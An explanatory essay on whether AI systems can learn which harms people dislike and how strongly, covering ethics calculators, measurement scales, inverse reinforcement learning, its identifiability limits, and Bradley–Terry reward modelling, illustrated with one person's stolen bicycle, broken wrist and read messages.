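# Can an AI system learn what people dislike having done to them, and how strongly?

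## What would a system have to learn?

Value learning is the area of AI research that studies systems that infer what people want from evidence, instead of pursuing a fixed goal written by a programmer. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the problem as building AI systems that first learn human values and then act on them. A narrower version of the problem is to learn only what people dislike having done to them, and how strongly. Several fields outside AI have worked on parts of this. Health economists put injuries and illnesses on a common scale to compare treatments, criminologists ask the public how serious various offences are, and psychologists have observed what people will pay to avoid pain. Social choice theorists study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

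The system would learn from what people do, choose and pay for, what they say in surveys, and how they rate descriptions of events. It would produce a list of treatments that people dislike, each with a severity, a number for how bad it is.

A system would have to learn both what people dislike having done to them and how much they dislike each thing. A list of harms would include having a bicycle stolen, being injured by a careless passer-by, and having a stranger read one's private messages. The list alone would be enough for a system that could always avoid everything on it, but few systems could. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to get her stolen bicycle back, and the quickest way is to go through the private messages of everybody who lives near the bicycle rack. The assistant needs to know how the severity of the theft compares with that of the snooping. The list also has to be complete,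 because the system will give no weight to a harm that isn't on it and will inflict that harm freely.

### Writing the numbers by hand

A person could invent the list of harms and their severities. *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, outlines a program that an artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most of what people can do) would consult before acting. The post lists "value destructions" and "value builds", roughly harms and benefits, and gives a formula for the weight of each. The program adds up the weights of each option's harms and benefits and recommends the option with the largest net gain or the smallest net loss. It breaks complicated harms into simpler ones. Arson, for example, counts as destroyed property plus a violated property right, plus pain or death if someone was inside.

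*Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to* gives the list as it stood in March 2024, with 55 entries. Ines's wrist fits well under unchosen physical pain and loss of function, and her bicycle under violation of the right to property. Her messages are harder to place, because the list has entries for the rights to life, body integrity and property but none for privacy. If Ines never finds out about the stranger, little on the list counts against him except an entry for going against one's conscience. The author expects to revise the list and could add privacy, but only after someone notices that it is missing.

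The weights are the weaker part. The author chose them by "feel" to match personal ethical intuitions, and tests them by checking that no recommendation comes out "crazy". The author argues that the weights could vary only within limited ranges before the results became obviously counterintuitive. That may be true, but the same person's intuitions supply both the weights and the test, so a calculator could pass every such test and still be badly wrong about Ines. One reader asked whether the author had compared the weights with the damages that civil courts award for injuries. The author had looked only at criminal sentences, and did not expect the first version to match civil damages very well. Another reader, commenting on the update, said the code had suggestively named variables but nothing to connect them to reality.

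That last complaint seems right, and the update half concedes it. It suggests that the weight of a rights violation could become "somewhat objective" if one knew how much a typical violation lowers people's positive experiences and how much effort they then spend on guarding against the next one. Those are quantities in the world, and somebody would have to measure them. In *Thoughts for and against an ASI figuring out ethics for itself*, the same author lists what a superintelligent system might use to do so: the psychology literature, videos of human behaviour, text from the internet, surveys, and perhaps surveillance data such as text messages and shopping histories. (Collecting the surveillance data would inflict one of Ines's three harms on a very large number of people.)

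### Four questions that sound like one

If researchers asked Ines how bad each of the three harms is, she could interpret the question in at least four ways, and her answers might differ depending on the interpretation. The answers below are invented but plausible.

| Question to Ines | Her order, worst first | Her reasons |
|---|---|---|
| How much would you dislike it happening to you? | wrist, messages, bicycle | Weeks of pain and no typing; the bicycle is old |
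| How much would you give up to spare your neighbour? | wrist, bicycle, messages | He rides to work, and he leaves his phone unlocked on café tables |
| How wrong is it? | messages, bicycle, wrist | The stranger had no excuse, the thief may have needed money, the passer-by meant no harm |
| What should the city act on first? | bicycle, wrist, messages | Secure racks are cheap and wider pavements would help a little; catching snoopers would take more snooping |

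The top row is the natural target for a system meant to avoid hurting Ines. If a developer mistook her moral judgements for her dislikes, the system would rate a broken wrist as the mildest of the three harms, and would run into her in the corridor if doing so protected her inbox. The rows also overlap. Ines may well mind a broken wrist more when somebody caused it on purpose, in which case her sense of wrong is part of her dislike.

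A case from the ethics calculator post shows that people's dislikes can differ greatly from their views about policy. Someone can flip a switch, which kills one person, or leave it alone, in which case everybody in the world gets pinched. Nearly everybody dislikes being pinched, but the author guesses that a large fraction of people would not want their own pinch counted, because they would not want the death on their conscience. A system that accurately measured billions of these small dislikes and added them up could kill the one person, even though many of the people it was acting for would be appalled.

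The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) concludes from an argument by the economist Amartya Sen that it does not seem possible to tie preferences closely to both a person's own welfare and her choices. People's preferences include their concern for others, their views on social justice and their commitments to traditions and moral ideas, all of which influence what they choose. If Ines gives money to a privacy charity, the gift could reflect any row of the table. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how far real people's choices depart from their own welfare.

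### What kind of number is a severity?

Philosophers and economists use "preference" to mean a comparison that somebody makes, as when Ines prefers X to Y. Disliking a single thing also involves a comparison, because to dislike something is roughly to prefer that it not happen.

A utility function u represents preferences as numbers. It assigns a number to each outcome so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when Ines prefers X to Y. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure. They now choose the numbers to fit the preferences, so a utility of −40 does not measure an amount of pain.

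Building them requires Ines's preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Her preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Real people's preferences can lack both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. To show how transitivity can fail, it describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up adds a negligible amount of pain. Every week he can move up one step and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. Each step seems worth taking, yet at the end he would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again.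 A system that learned only from his weekly choices would wrongly infer that severe pain hardly bothers him.

Even when preferences are orderly enough to represent with numbers, it matters how much information the numbers contain. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent.

An ordinal scale records only order, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals. If Ines ranks her own harms as in the top row of the table, the utilities −1, −2 and −3 for bicycle, messages and wrist represent her ranking, and so do −1, −2 and −900. The ranking shows that the wrist is worse than the messages, but not how much worse. Stevens noted that most scales in psychology are ordinal and that psychologists take means of them anyway, though the means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are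 unequal. He did not want to forbid the practice, because it often produces useful results.

An interval scale also fixes the relative size of the gaps. Replacing every utility u with au + b, for any positive a and any b, loses no information. The usual way to get such a scale for preferences is to look at gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Suppose Ines is indifferent between having her messages read for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the broken wrist and a 60% chance of the stolen bicycle. If we set the bicycle at 0 and the wrist at −100, the gamble's expected utility is 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 0 = −40, so the messages also have a utility of −40. The gap between bicycle and messages is two thirds of the gap between messages and wrist, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

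Because the zero was arbitrary, these numbers don't show that the wrist is two and a half times as bad as the messages. Subtracting 100 from every number would put the wrist at −200 and the messages at −140, a ratio of about 1.4. Similarly, 20 °C looks like twice 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.

Saying that one outcome is "twice as bad" as another requires a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity being measured and only the unit is arbitrary. Length has such a scale. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres, and so also in inches or light years. Severity can have a ratio scale too, if the measurements include the outcome in which nothing happens. Suppose Ines is also indifferent between losing the bicycle for certain and a 20% chance of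 the broken wrist with an 80% chance of nothing. If nothing is set at 0 and the wrist at −100, the bicycle is at −20 and the messages are at 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × (−20) = −52. Severity is then the distance below zero, and the wrist is five times as bad for Ines as the theft. Stevens made the same point about time, where calendar dates form an interval scale and the periods between them form a ratio scale. The figure of five still depends on Ines's attitude to gambles, and it can't be used to compare how bad a broken wrist is for her and for somebody else.

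The decisions a system makes determine how much it must learn about the strength of people's dislikes. To choose between two certain harms, it needs only their order. To weigh a small risk of a broken wrist against certain snooping, it needs an interval scale. To add harms up, as in comparing five stolen bicycles with one broken wrist, it needs a ratio scale and the assumption that five thefts are five times as bad as one. The ethics calculator adds harms up, so it has the strictest requirements of the three, but its weights were set by feel.

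*Creating a Conscience Calculator to Guard Rail an AGI*, a later paper by the same author, moves partly away from plain addition. It sorts wrongs into two levels, and no number of lower-level wrongs can outweigh a higher-level one. For example, a lifetime of lying might weigh less on the conscience than a single murder. If people's dislikes work the same way, one number per harm is not enough for a system that adds harms together, because enough lies of any fixed severity would eventually total more than the murder.

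### Choices and answers

Evidence about preferences comes in two main kinds. An observer infers revealed preferences from what people do. In the simplest version, if Ines takes X when she could have had Y, the observer concludes that X is at least as good as Y for her. Stated preferences are those people report when asked.

Choices are useful evidence because something is at stake, but they depend on more than preferences. If Ines uses a cheap lock on her bicycle, she may not much mind losing the bicycle, or she may believe that nobody steals bicycles on her street. People also sometimes fail to choose what they want. Sotala describes a test in which small children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the other one. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with five treats and get the one with two. An observer who relied on these choices would wrongly conclude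 that they prefer fewer treats. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They identify five factors that make a gap between the two more likely.

Asking people can reveal preferences that their choices don't. Hardly anyone has had to choose between a broken wrist and a stranger going through their phone, but Ines can say which she would rather avoid. One can treat her answer as a report on her own mind, which she knows better than others do, or as one more piece of behaviour to explain. Treating it as a report assumes that she knows the answer, but the ethics calculator's author doubts that most people really know what they want.

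AI developers already collect many judgements of this kind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method, and versions of it are now commonly used to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers from an AI system and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. The developers then train the system to produce answers that score highly. Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They deliberately left aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. A reward model like this contains no list of harms and does not separate the rows of Ines's table. A rater who marks down an answer that helps someone read his partner's messages may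 be imagining the same thing happening to her, judging the man, or following the company's guidelines, but she submits the same comparison in each case. Each comparison also records only which answer the rater preferred, not by how much, so any information about strength has to come from the formula that turns many picks into scores, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

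## Can dislikes be read off from behaviour alone?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from the behaviour. A system that solved it could learn a person's dislikes by watching them, without asking.

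Suppose Ines walks home from work every evening. The quickest way is through a dark street, and a well-lit road takes seven minutes longer. The system needs a description of the choices open to her and where each one leads. It also needs a record of what she chose, in this case the lit road on 90% of evenings. Somebody then has to supply a rule that links what she wants to what she does. The system uses that rule to search for the reward function that makes the record most probable.

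The usual rule is noisily rational choice, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that she chooses option a, U(a) is its utility, the sum runs over all the options b, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably. When one choice leads to others, U(a) includes the rewards she can expect later, usually weighted less the further off they are.

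The formula turns frequencies into differences in utility. If we divide one option's probability by the other's and take the natural logarithm, we get

ln(P(lit) / P(dark)) = β × (U(lit) − U(dark))

If we measure utility in minutes of walking, and the darkness is as bad for Ines as d extra minutes, then the difference in utility is d − 7. The left-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. The system can't find d from this equation alone, because β is also unknown. For example, d is about 11 minutes if β is 0.5, but about 29 minutes if β is 0.1. Suppose roadworks then stretch the detour to 15 minutes, and she takes the lit road on only 70% of evenings. That gives a second equation, and solving the two together gives a β of about 0.17 and a d of about 20 minutes.

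Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. In the economists' version, Ines always takes the option that is best for her, but the observer can't see everything that matters to her on a given evening, such as rain or a heavy bag. If the unseen part follows a particular probability distribution, her choices look random to the observer in the way the formula describes. So on the evenings when Ines took the dark street, she may have made a mistake, or she may have had a good reason that the system missed.

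The method works on a large scale. The biggest application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Better routes are useful even if the reward function is wrong about why people drive as they do, but a system meant to learn what people dislike needs to get the reasons right.

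### Many reward functions fit the same walk

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, also described its first difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem for a person who always acts optimally. A reward function R fits her behaviour exactly when, for every action a,

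(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each situation. P gives the chances of moving from one situation to another if she behaves as usual, and Pₐ gives the chances if she takes action a instead. The factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means she could never gain by doing something different once and then going back to her usual behaviour.

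If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is also zero, so the condition holds whatever Ines does. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer either road, so they could walk exactly as she does.

Rawat and Rust point out another useless solution for models that assume noisily rational choice. If each action is given a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, the model reproduces her behaviour perfectly. But this reward only restates what she did, and it predicts badly when the world changes. A system that had learned a reward for turning right at the corner would expect her to keep turning right after the city moved the street lamps to the other road.

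Changes in the world can therefore serve as evidence, as the roadworks did. Amin and Singh ask how much an observer could learn by making such changes deliberately. They first imagine an experimenter who can decide what every action leads to. The experimenter offers choices between pairs of situations until the best and the worst are clear, then uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's gamble method to place every other situation between them, relying on actions instead of answers. The procedure needs few experiments, because their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

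Even this experimenter can't learn whether one harm is five times as bad as another. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change what the person does in any environment, so the experiments recover rewards only on an interval scale. They also can't rule out the zero reward function, which Amin and Singh simply set aside.

Less powerful experimenters still gain a lot from watching behaviour in varied environments. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a maze of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best inference from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Moving the walls and watching again narrowed down the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to find a noisily rational person's rewards up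 to a constant.

These results are encouraging for mazes, but they depend on knowing the rule that links the person's goals to her actions. Using the full procedure to study harms would also be deeply unethical, because every gamble would expose her to a risk of the worst outcome.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is p(R). They also assume the observer knows exactly how she would act in every situation, so further watching couldn't help.

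For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce the first from the second, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Suppose, for simplicity, that Ines takes the lit road every evening. Each explanation below fits her walks perfectly. The last column shows what an assistant that believed the explanation would do if the lit road closed for a month and Ines could take a taxi instead.

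| Explanation | How she plans | Reward for the dark street | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Picks the best option | Negative | Books the taxi |
| Reversal | Picks the worst option | Positive | Sends her down the dark street |
| Habit | Takes the lit road whatever she wants | Zero | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

Observation can't rule out any of these, and choosing the wrong one can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible. That reward function, like every other, is compatible with Ines's behaviour.

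Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to infer dislikes from behaviour, even though the reversal seems absurdly contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A preference for simplicity does allow many other inferences that are impossible without assumptions.

The simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Ines's behaviour generates that behaviour when the planner is run on the reward function, so a program for the behaviour is hardly any longer than a program for the pair. A few more lines turn the behaviour into the habit explanation, in which the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, and the reward is set to zero. The habit explanation is therefore about as short as any explanation can be. The reversed explanation is even easier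 to construct, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. If a short program describes Ines as disliking the dark street and sensibly avoiding it, a program of almost the same length describes her as loving it and failing to go there.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Simplicity would favour the habit over the dislike only if the sensible explanation is longer, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is but don't prove it. A sensible explanation has to give the size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree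 about which choices are irrational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. An explanation that settled all this would contain a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

The reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture, so it is the more secure half of the result. The habit explanation is also less strange than it looks, because the shortest program for Ines's habit might well contain a line that computes how unpleasant each street is. But the program's shortness is no reason to call that line her preference. Favouring simple explanations can therefore help a system predict her next walk without settling what the system should do for her.

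### Assuming something about people

In practice nobody believes the reversal. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. They hope a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

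A system could plausibly avoid crude errors by assuming only that people usually move towards what they want, since that would rule out the reversal. Estimating how strong a dislike is requires more assumptions. Ten of Ines's twenty minutes might come from overestimating the danger, and to subtract those, the system needs a view of how people misjudge danger.

One approach is to learn a person's biases and goals together. Owain Evans and co-authors did this with a list of possible biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to the present. Their method uses Bayesian inference to find the combinations of bias and preference that best explain what a person did. They also showed why it is a poor substitute to assume that people choose rationally apart from random noise. If somebody makes the same mistake every day, then under that assumption, the repetition counts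 as evidence that she wants the result.

Giving too much weight to the present is the best-studied of these biases. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits human behaviour better. The difference matters because hyperbolic discounters change their minds. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person for whom joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is 30. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

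Someone who watched a woman buy gym memberships and not use them might conclude that she hates exercise, or that she enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how she discounts future rewards. For nearly any environment of bounded length, and any true reward function, there is another reward function that would produce the same behaviour in her but has a different best course of action for somebody who discounts exponentially at another rate. A system designed to help her act on steadier preferences therefore couldn't tell from her behaviour which course those preferences favour, however long it watched. The theorem covers behaviour in one fixed environment, so it doesn't rule out learning more by varying the environment.

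Other biases may be hard to detect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports an attempt to infer the attention biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from their driving. Some biases that could matter more, such as a tendency to ignore parked cars, were harder to identify because the drivers' attention to whatever mattered for their route outweighed them. People also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that research on learning people's mistakes has assumed that they behave the same way throughout, which would not be true of Ines in her first weeks in a new city.

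Another option is to do without an explicit rule. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes how to train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour with known rewards. This works for any kind of behaviour, as long as people behave the same way in training and in use. But a developer who wanted to use it for harms would first need examples labelled with the correct severities, which somebody would have to measure by other means.

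### How much does a slightly wrong rule matter?

No rule will describe people's behaviour exactly, so it matters how quickly the inferences go wrong as the rule becomes less accurate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact mathematical conditions for how far a person's behaviour can differ from each standard rule before the inferred rewards become faulty. They also review earlier experiments by Chan and co-authors, in which wrong rules led to large errors in the inferred rewards and more accurate rules reduced them. Learning the rule from data might help, but Shah and co-authors tried this and met serious practical difficulties.

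Tests on real people are rarer than theorems. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. They compared the standard rule, under which people plan over the whole future, with one under which people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. On episodes kept out of the training data, the new rule correctly predicted 65% of actions for crossing and 72% for driving, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard rule.

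The inferred rewards changed much less. Rewards from the two rules correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, while rerunning the same method gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for driving. A wrong assumption about foresight therefore changed the inferred rewards here little more than rerunning the method did, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the impossibility results.

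Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right, though. A model that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted them better than both, at 69% and 79%, so good predictions are weak evidence that a system has learned what people care about. The study's outside check was also on foresight. Kim and colleagues compared it with questionnaires about anxiety and impulsiveness, and some of the correlations were weak. Nobody checked the inferred rewards against what the participants said they wanted. And since participants only lost points in a game when they collided, the study couldn't have shown how much anyone minds being hit by a car.

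### Why harm is a hard case

The system could estimate Ines's dislike at twenty minutes because she sometimes took the dark street. If she had never taken it, the system would know much less about how strongly she dislikes it. Suppose β is still 0.17 and the detour still takes seven minutes, but she takes the lit road on all 200 evenings. A dislike equal to 400 minutes of walking makes that record only about twice as probable as a dislike equal to 40 minutes does. People avoid worse harms more consistently, but perfectly consistent avoidance shows little more than that they dislike the harm more than the effort of avoiding it. Locking a phone takes a second, so a locked phone could belong to somebody who would mind a snooper slightly or to somebody who would be devastated.

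Amin and Singh's analysis has the same gap. An observer who sees only the path somebody took learns what that person chose only in the situations they reached. Making people give up more to avoid a harm would help, as experimenters do when they ask people to pay to escape pain. But there is no record of how people respond to a harm that nobody has yet met.

People usually avoid a risk of harm rather than a certain harm, so their behaviour also depends on how likely they think the harm is. Suppose that Ines avoids the dark street only because she might be robbed there. If she puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 per walk, her twenty-minute detour implies that a robbery is as bad as 20,000 minutes of walking, or about two weeks. If she puts it at 1 in 100,000, the same detour implies nearly four years. Economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities,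 which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Sometimes researchers can instead infer beliefs from known preferences. They have done this for professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves, because they can safely assume that the players want to win. With harms, an observer usually knows neither how likely people think the harm is nor how bad it would be for them.

People who undergo a harm may have had no way to avoid it. The lit road might have a gate that somebody has locked before Ines arrives on three evenings in ten. She would then walk through the dark street on all of those evenings and on a tenth of the others. A system that has no information about the gate would observe her in the dark street 37% of the time and, with the same β, estimate her dislike of the darkness at about 10 minutes instead of 20. If the gate were always locked, she would take the dark street every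 night, and the system would conclude that she hardly minded it or even liked it. Skalse and Abate note from earlier research that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases. Such mistakes would most affect people with few options, because a system would underestimate how much they dislike the things they can't avoid.

People could deliberately supply some of the missing evidence. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a setting in 2016, called an assistance game, in which the person and the system both do well exactly when things go well for the person. Since she knows that the system is learning from her, she has a reason to act in ways that teach it. Ines could accept a detour of 19 minutes while the system watched and refuse one of 21, which would show it in two walks how strong her dislike is.

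The system would still have to assume something about how the person chooses what to show it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* mentions a version of the game in which a robot helps somebody who is still finding out which options are good, and who is assumed to be either noisily optimal or a greedy learner. The person at risk may also not be a player in the game. When Ines asks an assistant to find her bicycle, she can teach it how much she wants the bicycle back, but the neighbours whose messages it might read have had no chance to teach it anything.

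## Can comparisons show how strong a dislike is?

A researcher could ask the neighbours directly which of two described harms they would dislike more. The neighbours don't have to suffer either harm to answer, and because the researcher chooses the options, a locked gate can't distort their choice. Comparisons are also quick to make. But each answer gives only an order, so any information about strength has to come from how often people give the same answer, or from something extra the researcher records with it.

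Suppose a researcher asks Ines, on many occasions and mixed in with other questions, whether various harms would be worse for her than having her bicycle stolen. Her answers vary a little from one occasion to the next. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns that variation into a distance:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here P(A) is the share of occasions on which she calls harm A worse than harm B, and s is severity. It is the formula for noisily rational choice with only two options and β set to 1. As with her walks home, the logarithm of the odds gives the gap, here in severity:

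s(A) − s(B) = ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A)))

If Ines calls the snooping worse than the theft 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The table adds two more harms, with invented percentages.

| Harm compared with the theft | How often she calls it worse | Gap, Bradley–Terry | Gap, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages read | 75% | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Broken wrist | 90% | 2.2 | 1.28 |
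| Losing a hand | 99% | 4.6 | 2.33 |

The last column uses an older model, proposed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that how bad a harm seems to Ines on a given occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution, the bell curve, and that she names whichever harm seems worse at the time. The gap between two harms is the point on the bell curve where the area to the left equals the observed share. Statisticians call this a probit model, and Bradley–Terry a logit model.

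The two models use different units, so only the ratios are comparable. In both, the wrist is about twice as far from the theft as the messages are. The hand is 4.2 times as far as the messages in Bradley–Terry and 3.4 times as far in Thurstone's model. For a harm that Ines called worse than the theft 99.9% of the time, the ratios would be 6.3 and 4.6. The choice of model therefore matters most for lopsided comparisons, where it takes a very large number of answers to find out which model is right.

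A researcher can check some of what the models imply. The wrist is 1.1 above the messages in Bradley–Terry, so Ines should call it worse about 75% of the time. If she does so 95% of the time, no set of severities fits all her answers.

If Ines were tired and answered less consistently, every gap would shrink with β fixed at 1, even though she would mind the harms as much as before. The scale also has no zero. To find one, the researcher would have to compare the theft with nothing happening, and Ines would always call the theft worse. A share of 100% has infinite odds, so the formula gives no usable distance between the theft and zero. Choice shares can therefore provide an interval scale at best.

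### When nearly every answer is the same

On the Bradley–Terry scale, losing a hand is only about twice as far from the theft as a broken wrist is. Ines would surely disagree. The remaining 1% of her answers are probably slips, in which she misread the question or pressed the wrong key. If one answer in a hundred is a slip, no harm can score more than 4.6 above the theft, not even losing both legs.

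Careful answering wouldn't solve the problem, because without slips both harms would get a share of 100% and an infinite gap. Estimates are also very unstable when the share is close to 100%. If one answer in a hundred changes, the gap at a share of 75% moves from 1.1 by about 0.05, while the gap at 99% drops from 4.6 to 3.9 or becomes infinite. The researcher would need about 19 times as many answers to measure the gap as precisely at 99% as at 75%.

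One remedy is to ask about harms that are close together. The researcher could build a ladder from the theft to the lost hand, with each harm slightly worse than the one below it, and add up the steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that people take longer to choose between close options, and that the researcher can't pick out close pairs without already knowing roughly how bad each option is. Adding up the steps also assumes that Ines's answers are equally noisy at the bottom and top of the ladder.

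A more basic problem is that choices can be nearly unanimous even when the difference between the options is small. Ines would say every time that losing 21 euros is worse than losing 20, though she hardly cares about the difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of chatbot answers. In one pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in each pair, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important. A choice share measures how easily people can tell which option is worse, which is only sometimes a good guide to how much worse it is.

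Datasets for training chatbots typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no share to observe. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that fitting a model to such one-off choices could in principle push the gaps towards infinity, since a larger gap always makes the recorded choice more probable. In practice, reward models are neural networks that tend to give similar answers similar scores, which keeps the gaps finite and lets the model learn something about strength by combining evidence from many pairs. In simulations where they knew the true utilities, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the gaps learned by ordinary Bradley–Terry training correlated with the true gaps. Plain comparisons therefore contain some information about strength, but a developer has little way of knowing how much.

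### What an order leaves out

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that learns only from ordinal comparisons can find the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of models on offer. Suppose a developer has to choose between two chatbots that differ on two prompts. The first gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better poem. The developer might prefer the first because they care more about the medical answer, or the second because they care more about the poem. In both cases the developer would judge the same answer better for each prompt, so the dataset of comparisons would be identical. An algorithm that learns only from that dataset must pick the same chatbot in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

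The theorem concerns one party's preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum take that party to be the developer. The problem would remain even if everyone agreed, so it is separate from the problem of adding up different people's dislikes.

The theorem also assumes that repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. If people's answers varied exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes, enough repeated comparisons would show how strong their preferences are. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Bradley–Terry, and the case against the model depends on examples like the spelling error.

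Harms are easier to compare than answers to different prompts. Raters don't usually have to say whether a better poem matters more than better medical advice, but a researcher can ask Ines to compare any two harms. Her ranking of the broken wrist, the snooping through her messages and the theft of her bicycle still doesn't show whether she would accept the broken wrist to avoid both of the other harms. The researcher could find out by asking her to compare the wrist with the other two together. That comparison is also ordinal, but it gives information about how strong her dislikes are, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles do.

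### Asking for an amount

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people about their willingness to pay. They showed labellers two chatbot answers and asked for the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. Five labellers, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers, made the over 25,000 judgements in the published dataset, CardinalPrefs. The labellers reported informally that naming an amount made each item take about 6–10% longer.

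The amounts look sensible in the two examples Whitfill and Slocum print. A labeller gave a value of 6.34 to getting a full answer about data structures instead of an error message, and 0.13 to getting a more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

To check the data more systematically, they trained one model on the amounts and another only on which answer the labeller preferred, then compared how well each model's scores predicted amounts left out of training. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. A model trained on amounts should be better at predicting them, so this mainly shows that the labellers weren't naming amounts at random and that Bradley–Terry training on preferences alone hadn't already recovered the amounts.

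Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts are evidence against Bradley–Terry because they cluster more tightly around the middle than the model's curve does. This argument seems weak because the curve describes how answers about one pair vary, and Bradley–Terry makes no assumption about how gaps are spread across thousands of pairs.

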